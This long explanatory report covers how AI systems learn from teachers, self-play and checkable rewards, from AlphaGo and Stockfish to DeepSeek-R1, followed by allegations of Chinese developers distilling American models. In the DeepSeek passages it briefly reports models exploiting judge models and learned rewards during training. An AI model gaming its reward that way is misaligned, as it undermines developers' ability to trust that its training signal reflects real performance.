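The copy earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. The ratings may not be comparable, because the two groups of players rarely meet, and programs may punish the copy's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. The teacher, Stockfish, could also have played better. Its rating rose to 2935 when it spent about the same total time searching the position as a whole, instead of 50 milliseconds on each move. Ruoss and colleagues write that their method is "unlikely to significantly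 outperform the oracle", meaning the program that supplies the scores.

### Overtaking human teachers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the company DeepMind trained AlphaGo to play Go.

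AlphaGo began by imitating human players. A network learned to predict the next move in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it was right in 57% of new positions. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The results of these games were the only new information used in training. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the original network, with neither using search.

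Self-play also supplied enough games for training. DeepMind trained a second network to predict the winner from a position. When the network trained on human games, it memorized their results and did badly on new ones, because positions from the same game are too alike to count as separate examples. DeepMind solved this by generating 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

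Once DeepMind added search, the network trained to imitate human players guided the search better than the stronger self-play network did, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The complete program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

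DeepMind trained the next version, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a network with random parameters and gave it only the rules. After 36 hours of self-play it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days over 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games.

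| Program | What it learned from | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Human moves, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Human moves, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human moves, then AlphaGo Zero's method | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee overstates the benefit of training without human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate comparison, two changes to the network's design each improved performance by about 600 Elo points. Together, they could explain most of AlphaGo Zero's lead of about 1,450 points.

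In a fairer test, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human moves and compared it with the self-play network after three days. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. It also played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours and finished far ahead. Copying trains a network to choose the move a person would have chosen, even when a better one exists.

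Learning from people first does not necessarily limit a system to human strength, though. AlphaGo Master began with human moves and still became much stronger than any person, because it then trained through self-play. AlphaGo Zero beat Master without learning from human moves, which shows that they were unnecessary. The win is only weak evidence that they held Master back, because Master also used hand-designed inputs that AlphaGo Zero did not.

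### How search becomes a teacher

AlphaGo Zero had no stronger player to copy, so it copied its own search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed a similar method and called it expert iteration. It repeats four steps:

1. The network plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. A search, guided by the network, finds a good move in each position. This is usually a better move than the network would have picked alone.
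3. The network trains to reproduce the search's choices.
4. The search starts using the improved network, which makes the search stronger too.

Step 3 is ordinary distillation, and the strength of the search limits how strong the network can become. But step 4 raises that limit before the next round. The network can keep learning from the search as long as the search can still improve on it.

Anthony and colleagues measured the steps separately in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They started with a search that used no network and played 10,000 simulated games before each move. A network trained on 400,000 of the search's moves won 87 of 162 games against it, roughly matching its teacher without doing any search. They then used the network to guide the same kind of search. The guided search beat the original in 97% of games, even though consulting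 the network halved its speed. With twice as many simulations but no network, the search would have won only 56% of games against the original.

This experiment also shows the benefit of copying more than the chosen move. One network learned only which move the search had picked, while another learned how much the search had explored each move. They were about equally good at predicting the search's choice, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger because it could tell close decisions from clear ones. Similarly, a language model learns more from a teacher's full probabilities than from its text.

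AlphaGo Zero's search ran 1,600 simulations for each move. Every simulation works its way down a tree of possible continuations. At each position it picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* *P* √(total visits) / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has found after that move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Total visits is the sum of *N* over all the moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. The search tries a move early if the network gave it a high probability, but keeps trying it only if the positions after it get good evaluations.

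Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 20%. If the search finds that B leads to better positions, it might spend 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations there. Training then pushes the network's probability for B from 20% towards 62.5%. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *π*(*a*) is the search's probability for move *a* and *p*(*a*) is the network's. The second term is the distillation loss from the section on copying, with the search in the teacher's place. In the first term, *v* is the network's prediction of the result and *z* is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

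AlphaGo Zero's evaluations could be wrong, but the result of every finished game corrected them. A language model that grades its own answers lacks this outside information. Games also showed whether training was working, without human graders or a stronger judge. A new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them.

After 40 days of training, the network without search was rated 3,055, more than 2,100 points below the full program and slightly below the version that had beaten Fan Hui. This is the same kind of loss as in the chess experiment, and it meant the network could still learn a lot from the search's results.

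Search is not necessary in training. AlphaGo's first stage of self-play did not use it, and Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero with no human games and no search. After five months of training on seven graphics chips, QZero reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. Game results were enough for it to learn from, although AlphaGo Zero's progress suggests that search can take a program much further.

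A program trained only by self-play may never encounter the strategies that would beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites a study in which people beat supposedly superhuman Go programs with strategies designed to exploit them. A program can therefore overtake every human player in ordinary games and still lose to one who knows what its training missed.

### A program trained on its rival's judgments

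Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learns chess much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Its large network is slow but judges positions very well, while Stockfish's small network is fast and less precise. In one comparison, reported in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Stockfish had to search about 81,000 positions to match Leela's strength, a search it can finish in a fraction of a second.

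Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions using rules that experts had written by hand. The team then trained a small network to predict the evaluation that Stockfish itself would reach with those rules after a moderately deep search. *Chess AI* (2021) likens this to multiplying the depth of the search, and it is close to a single round of expert iteration. In August 2020, before Stockfish had used any of Leela's data, the team reported that the network raised its rating by about 90 Elo points.

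On 14 June 2021, Stockfish adopted a network trained on positions from Leela's games against itself. The Leela Chess Zero project, which had published the data for anyone to use, welcomed the change in *The importance of open data* (2021). For Stockfish 14, released soon afterwards, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. Most of the scores came from Leela, according to Connor McMonigle, another engine author, in Apostol's forum thread *NNUE training set generation*. Training Stockfish's small network takes far less effort than training Leela's, as *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out, so Stockfish benefited from Leela's self-play without having to repeat it.

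The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game match between the two best programs. The scores below come from the results listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Dates | Stockfish's score against Leela | Stockfish's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | May–July 2020 | 53.5–46.5 | Hand-written |
| 19 | August–October 2020 | 54.5–45.5 | Network, own scores |
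| 20 | December 2020–February 2021 | 53–47 | Network, own scores |
| 21 | May–August 2021 | 56–44 | Network, Leela's scores added |
| 23 | August–November 2022 | 58.5–41.5 | As above |
| 24 | February–April 2023 | 52–48 | As above |
| 25 | August–October 2023 | 52–48 | As above |
| 26 | May–June 2024 | 57–43 | As above |
| 27 | October 2024–January 2025 | 58.5–41.5 | As above |
| 28 | June–September 2025 | 57.5–42.5 | As above |

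Stockfish was already beating Leela a year before it trained on Leela's scores. It averaged 53.7 points in the three finals before that training and 55.9 in the seven after it, so its lead grew from about 25 Elo points to about 41. A difference that small could be chance, and both programs changed a great deal over these years.

The matches are also an imprecise measure of any single improvement. Stockfish's first network gained it 90 points against its own older version, yet its score against Leela rose by only one game between seasons 18 and 19. Hardware also affects the results, because Leela relies on graphics chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. Enthusiasts argue about whether the championship favours one of them, as in the thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, to which Rosenthal contributed.

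In 2026 Leela came third in the qualifying division and missed the final. It scored 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and a newcomer, Reckless, with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59–41 for its twelfth title in a row. A contributor to Blass's thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) noted that Leela had still scored half the points in its few qualifying-division games against Stockfish.

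Direct tests give a better idea of how much the borrowed scores added. When Stockfish first switched to Leela's data, the new network gained 3.6 points (±3.3) in short games and 2.7 (±2.4) in longer ones, according to developers' notes reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021). Stockfish 14 was much stronger than its predecessor, but its network also had a new design, so that improvement can't be attributed to Leela's scores alone.

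By March 2022, the Stockfish team had compared a network trained on both programs' scores with one trained on Stockfish's alone, and found that the first was about 20 points stronger. In *Leela data worth +20 elo* (Schröder and other chess programmers, 2022), Schröder argued that 20 points is a lot for a program as strong as Stockfish, and guessed that a weaker one would have gained about 100. The gain probably did not come just from having more data. Elsewhere in the same thread, where Kahre and others (2022) were arguing about shared networks, the Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk estimated that about four billion positions were enough to prevent overfitting and that any more would add only two or three points.

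The order of training mattered too. According to Sobczyk, networks did best if they learned from Stockfish's scores first and from a mixture afterwards, though nobody knew why. The score that the network learns to predict has the form

*λ* × (evaluation) + (1 − *λ*) × (result of the game),

with the evaluation converted to a chance of winning. The best value of *λ* for the mixed data had once been about 0.8. It rose to 1, which leaves out the result, after the developers began to skip many of the positions where Leela's evaluation disagreed with the result. Even then, the outcomes of games still helped decide which of Leela's judgments Stockfish learned from.

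The estimate of 20 points is small compared with Stockfish's other gains. Its first network, trained on its own searches, had added more than four times as much. Over the five years to 2021, the program improved by about 80 points a year, so 20 points is roughly three months of ordinary progress. The Stockfish team nevertheless called the combined data "essential for the progress made" in version 14 and, in its notes on version 17, described Leela's data as essential for training its networks. A later network added about 9.5 billion more of Leela's positions, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614* (2022). No recent test compares Stockfish with a version that never used Leela's data, so the total benefit by 2026 could be larger than 20 points.

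Stockfish's lead therefore doesn't prove that a weaker program can overtake its teacher by learning from the teacher's scores, but it does show that a program can learn from a rival's judgments and still be stronger if it has a strength the rival lacks. Leela's accuracy may limit how well Stockfish's network evaluates a single position, but Stockfish evaluates millions of positions before choosing a move. The copy that Ruoss and colleagues trained had to rely on its evaluations alone. In Hex, too, the copy only matched its teacher until it was combined with search.

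### What games offer that other tasks lack

Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero. The most important item is a complete set of rules, which lets the search work out exactly which position follows from any sequence of moves. Programming and formal mathematics offer something similar, since a computer can run a program or check each step of a proof. But a model that advises a patient or negotiates a contract has to predict how the other person would react, and its search is only as good as those predictions.

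Each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games also ended with a result that was certainly right and took only computing time to produce. Even in Go, DeepMind had to train with a version of the scoring rules that works for any final position, because people normally stop playing once they agree who controls which areas. Most writing, advice and research has no comparable scoring rule, so training has to rely on fallible judges.

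Search is less useful for training when there are no true results to check it against. Gao and colleagues found that when a fallible judge picks from more and more answers, the quality of its picks eventually falls. A Go program's evaluations are also fallible, but its training keeps correcting them with the results of games. QZero's method suggests that true results matter more than search, because they can support training without search, while search that relies on an uncorrected judge can improve answers only up to a point.

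Games are also convenient because a program playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. The opponent improves as the program does, so neither a teacher nor a human has to find harder problems. A language model that can already solve its training problems needs new ones. Self-play for language models, covered in the next section, has to create problems that are hard enough to learn from but still possible to check.

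The most important difference between these systems for the gap between developers is whether the follower needs anything from the leader. The copy of Stockfish stayed below its teacher because its training didn't use the exact rules of chess or the true results of games. AlphaGo Zero trained on the rules and results of Go and didn't need a teacher. Where tasks allow this kind of training, a leader can't protect its position by keeping its models' answers secret, although it can still stay ahead with more computing power or better methods. QZero reached AlphaGo's level with seven graphics chips, but it did so ten years after AlphaGo.

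## Tests, self-play and human data as signals from outside the teacher

AlphaGo Zero could overtake every human player because the result of each game remained a correct signal however strong the program became. Language models can learn from similar signals, such as tests that code has to pass or known answers to maths problems. These signals don't come from a teacher, so a teacher's ability doesn't limit what a follower can learn from them.

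### Sample, check, reinforce

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had gone through pre-training only. It then used reinforcement learning on questions in maths, programming, science and logic. Each training step had three parts:

1. **Sample.** The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, setting out its reasoning before the final answer.
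2. **Check.** A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave a reward for a right answer. A separate reward, with equal weight, checked only that the answer had the required format.
3. **Reinforce.** Training made the high-scoring answers in each group more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable.

The formula from the section on grades sets the strength of each push. Leaving format aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right one gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If only one is right, it gets +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.3, so a right answer has a larger effect when right answers are rarer.

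The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek also left out worked solutions because it thought human methods might keep the model from finding better ones. It avoided using another model as a judge because, in large-scale training, the model being trained tends to exploit the judge.

R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew much longer during training, and the model began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

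R1-Zero still had some input from teachers, because some of the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that such data may have made the base model good at guessing before reinforcement learning began.

DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model for its next model, R1, on a few thousand worked solutions before reinforcement learning, a step called a cold start. This was mainly to make the reasoning readable, since R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. R1-Zero generated the solutions. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers, and human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote them in a more natural style. R1 then went through reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

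| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the cold start | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

After the cold start, the model scored 19 points below R1-Zero in maths, but the finished R1 scored two points above it. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on science questions. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, also found the two almost level on its first set, at 14% for R1-Zero and 15% for R1. R1 was much better at programming contests and following instructions, but it had also received more data and more training, so we can't attribute all of that improvement to the cold start. The comparison also doesn't show how much a stronger teacher's solutions would have helped,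 because the cold-start solutions came from R1-Zero.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning needs at least one success to reinforce. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same score, so the question contributes nothing to training. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this cold-start problem is particularly severe when the model has never encountered the subject or the style of reasoning.

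If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate | Average attempts until the first success | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 29 | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 0.16% |

At a success rate of 1 in 10, most groups of attempts contain a success to reinforce, but at 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 625 does. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, finding one success at the lower rate would take 100 million tokens on average.

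A teacher's worked examples can solve this problem even if they aren't very good. Suppose they raise the follower's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The follower is still far worse than a competent teacher, but useful groups are now about 90 times as common, and the follower can learn from its own successes. How far training can go then depends on the check. Nvidia's follower, from the first section, overtook its teacher in competitive programming this way.

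A developer without a teacher can still get the first successes by starting with easier problems, or by giving the model most of a solution and letting it finish. R1-Zero needed neither, since its base model already solved about one AIME problem in six. Results like this support the argument, examined in the next section, that Chinese developers no longer need to distil American models.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

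Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already sometimes produces. Some researchers therefore doubt that it adds any abilities, and argue that it makes the model more reliable at what it could already do.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all.

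Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Say a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at *k* = 1, but as *k* grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems on one maths benchmark than its trained version did. In a separate training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

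Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. For each model, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The base model also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the trained model wrote, which suggests that reinforcement learning selects among methods a model already has. By contrast, a model that had copied DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every *k*, which suggests that copying can teach new methods.

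*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence against Yue and colleagues' result. Some studies found more correct reasoning after training when they graded the reasoning as well as the final answer, and another found that longer, carefully controlled training extended what the model could solve. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to current methods, and suggest that larger scale, better exploration or tasks with many steps might change it. Their main experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero.

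Cai and colleagues' own experiment combines reinforcement learning with a little help from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem. For each model, they picked ten problems it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it had not solved at all. The model trained on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated this three times with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

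On three maths tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, but fell by 0.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. About 60 worked solutions were enough to extend what the models could solve. This partly supports both sides. The new methods may have come from the teacher, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but so few examples could hardly have covered everything the models went on to solve.

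Making a model more reliable at individual steps can also enable it to complete long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. The model can now do a task that was practically impossible before, without having learned any new kind of step, and further training can build on that success.

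The evidence suggests that short training runs on small models mostly make existing skills reliable, but it doesn't establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. Even if reinforcement learning can't add new skills, the limit is what the follower's base model can do in many attempts, and that can be well above the teacher's accuracy. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems the trained models solved in a single attempt (pass@1) was still more than 40 percentage points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). A follower with a strong base model therefore has a lot to gain from checks on its answers, even if it learns no new skills from them.

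### Models that set their own problems

In self-play for language models, a copy of the model, or the same model in another role, writes problems for the model to solve. In an early method called SPIN, a model instead competed with its previous version to produce text more like human examples. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), SPIN provably ends up matching those examples, so it has the same ceiling as copying.

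In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write short programs and solve puzzles about them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list turns the input [1, 2] into the output [2, 4]. The model is given two of the three parts and has to work out the third. When the program is missing, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs the programs, so the correct answers don't depend on the model's judgment.

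The model gets one reward for solving a puzzle and another for setting one. The reward for setting a puzzle is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that solve it, so harder puzzles earn more. If no attempt solves the puzzle, the reward for setting it is zero.

Self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter programming model's average score from 40.2% to 50.4% across maths and programming tests that it had not trained for. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6%. In maths alone, however, the self-play model scored 39.1%, while several models trained on human maths problems scored above 41%.

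Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest levelled off early on the kinds of puzzle it trained on. A developer with a better base model would therefore probably gain more from the same method. "Zero data" refers only to the problems, because the base models had already learned from human text in pre-training.

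Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried self-play without a mechanical check. A challenger writes maths questions, a solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The challenger's reward, apart from a penalty for repetition, is

1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

where *p* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. It is highest when the solver is split evenly. The table gives the results for a model with 4 billion parameters, with GPT-4o's answers as the standard for judging the labels.

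| Stage | Average maths score | Share of labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 79% |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 69% |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 63% |
| Round 4 | 46.5 | not reported |

Most of the gain came in the first round. As the questions got harder, the vote produced wrong labels more often, and the score fell in the fourth round. Smaller models peaked sooner. The wrong labels are a likely cause of these declines, though Huang and colleagues did not isolate their effect.

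Self-play can also fail when the problems are bad, even if a program checks the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of programs it had written. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, the model's accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward came from running the programs. The training set had filled with programs whose output changed from one run to the next, for instance because it depended on a random ordering.

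Accuracy also fell below 1% with a partial filter, which let through 40% of the bad programs. Rad and colleagues' equation, from the section on grades, would not predict this collapse, because the filter still admitted good programs more often than bad ones. The equation assumes a fixed set of problems, but in self-play, bad problems change the model that writes the next ones, so errors build up.

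With a strict filter, training levelled off instead of collapsing. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems, and stopped improving after about 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the problems it proposed were usable. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

Newer systems are designed to keep the problems useful for longer. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a third role, a guide that rates the quality of each new problem, and has the problem-setter work from problems the solver has so far failed. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that search for information, and reports that the resulting models match or beat those trained on human questions.

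A follower trained this way can even outperform a much larger model on a narrow task. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to translate optimization problems from words into mathematics without any expert solutions, while standard optimization software checked its work. It outperformed GLM-5, a general-purpose model with 744 billion parameters.

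Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed human text as well. One model searches for computer programs whose output is useful training data for another. Predictions of natural data improved steadily with more computing power, though neither model had trained on natural data. This is a proof of concept, not yet a substitute for ordinary pre-training.

### Proofs that nobody had written

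R1-Zero's maths reward required a known answer, so somebody had to have solved each problem already. But in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, a model can earn a reward for proving a statement that nobody has proved before.

In November 2026, this kind of check confirmed a result that no human source contained. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day.

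According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude therefore didn't work alone, and we can't tell from the proof which part of its training provided the ability. But Claude had no proof to copy, so a model can go beyond its human sources, at least where a computer can check the result.

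Any developer can use Lean, including one that trails the frontier. But so can the leader, so checks don't by themselves narrow the gap.

### What human experts add

Human experts still supply much of the material for this training. R1-Zero's maths problems came from exams and competitions, and some of its programming tasks came from bugs reported in real software. Leading American developers also buy material from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay specialists in fields like medicine, science and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning.

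Huang and colleagues measured what human-labelled maths problems add to self-play. The table shows average maths scores from the best round of training.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| Human-labelled problems | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| Self-play | 49.1 | 53.6 |
| Self-play, then human-labelled problems | 51.3 | 56.8 |

The two methods performed about equally well, and combining them worked better than either alone. One plausible reason is that the human labels were correct more often than the solver's votes. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* reports a similar benefit from a small set of problems with known answers but no worked solutions, which raised the self-trained model's average above that of every earlier method.

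How far the model can improve depends on what the experts provide. If they write solutions for it to copy, the limits from the section on copying apply, although a model can combine the knowledge of many specialists. If they write problems, tests or grading criteria, the model can find solutions the experts would not have thought of. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, for example, physicians' criteria let a follower improve well beyond the model that graded it.

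Human data matters most where no mechanical check exists. Huang and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to creative writing or conversation, for example. *SARL* (2026) calls the reliance on checkable answers a "bottleneck of verifiability". Even in maths, DeepSeek excluded proofs from R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness was hard to determine. Lean can check proofs mechanically, but only if they are written in its own language.

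For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples that human annotators had helped create. It also trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, after another DeepSeek model had chosen the better answer in each pair. But it used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, because R1 began to exploit them when it trained on them for longer.

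Some tasks have a reliable check that is too slow to use in training. Testing repairs to large programs took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3. Later developers have made more progress on software repairs, as the gains of Nvidia's follower show. A clinical trial or a business plan can take years to produce a result, so training for such work still has to rely on what experts think will succeed.

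## What followers have taken from frontier models, and what it was worth

Developers rarely publish what they trained their models on, so much of the evidence about copying from frontier models comes from the companies that own them. The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers that wanted to improve their own models.

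| Developer | Exchanges | What the developer was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe answers |

### Answers, tasks and grades

Followers used some of the exchanges to collect answers to copy. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Training on this material is distillation from text and has the ceiling described in the section on copying.

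Other exchanges may have collected tasks for the follower to train on. According to Anthropic, a developer can use a frontier model to write the tens of thousands of different tasks that reinforcement learning needs. The follower then solves them itself. If a program can check the solutions, Claude's ability doesn't limit how good the follower can get, although it affects how hard and varied the tasks are. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 16 million exchanges collected answers and how many collected tasks, so we can't tell how much of the resulting training was limited by Claude's ability.

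DeepSeek also used Claude as a judge. The grades made up only part of its 150,000 exchanges, and even 150,000 grades would have lasted fewer than 150 updates at the rate Qu and colleagues' proof-writing model used them. But DeepSeek could have used them to train its own judge, as Su and colleagues did with a similar number of verdicts, and then it would not have needed Claude during reinforcement learning.

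Anthropic noticed MiniMax's requests before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic released a new version of Claude in the meantime, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. A follower can therefore change teachers almost at once, but it still has to train and release a model before it benefits.

### Later accusations and the Chinese record

OpenAI and Google also complained of distillation in February, and Google described a case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In June, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic made the accusation in a letter that Reuters saw, and that it covered exchanges between 22 April and 5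 June. The total for those six weeks or so was higher than the total Anthropic had attributed to the other three developers combined.

These counts all come from Anthropic, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified. SCSP is an American think tank that wants stronger protection for the country's lead. Anthropic also has an interest, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and presents distillation as a reason to keep them.

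In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in a joint advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the models each allegedly used. According to the advisory, Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

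The agencies' lists of source models need careful reading. They include GPT-5 among the twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1, which came out in early 2025, because GPT-5 wasn't released until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, which is an open-weight model.

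China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models, and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Chinese documents contradict the denial. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried. Three of its examples are:

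- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having GPT-4o mini translate them, and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
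- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model that coordinates agents working on programming problems.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal of distillation was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI across manufacturing, though its documents contain no instruction for companies to use American models.

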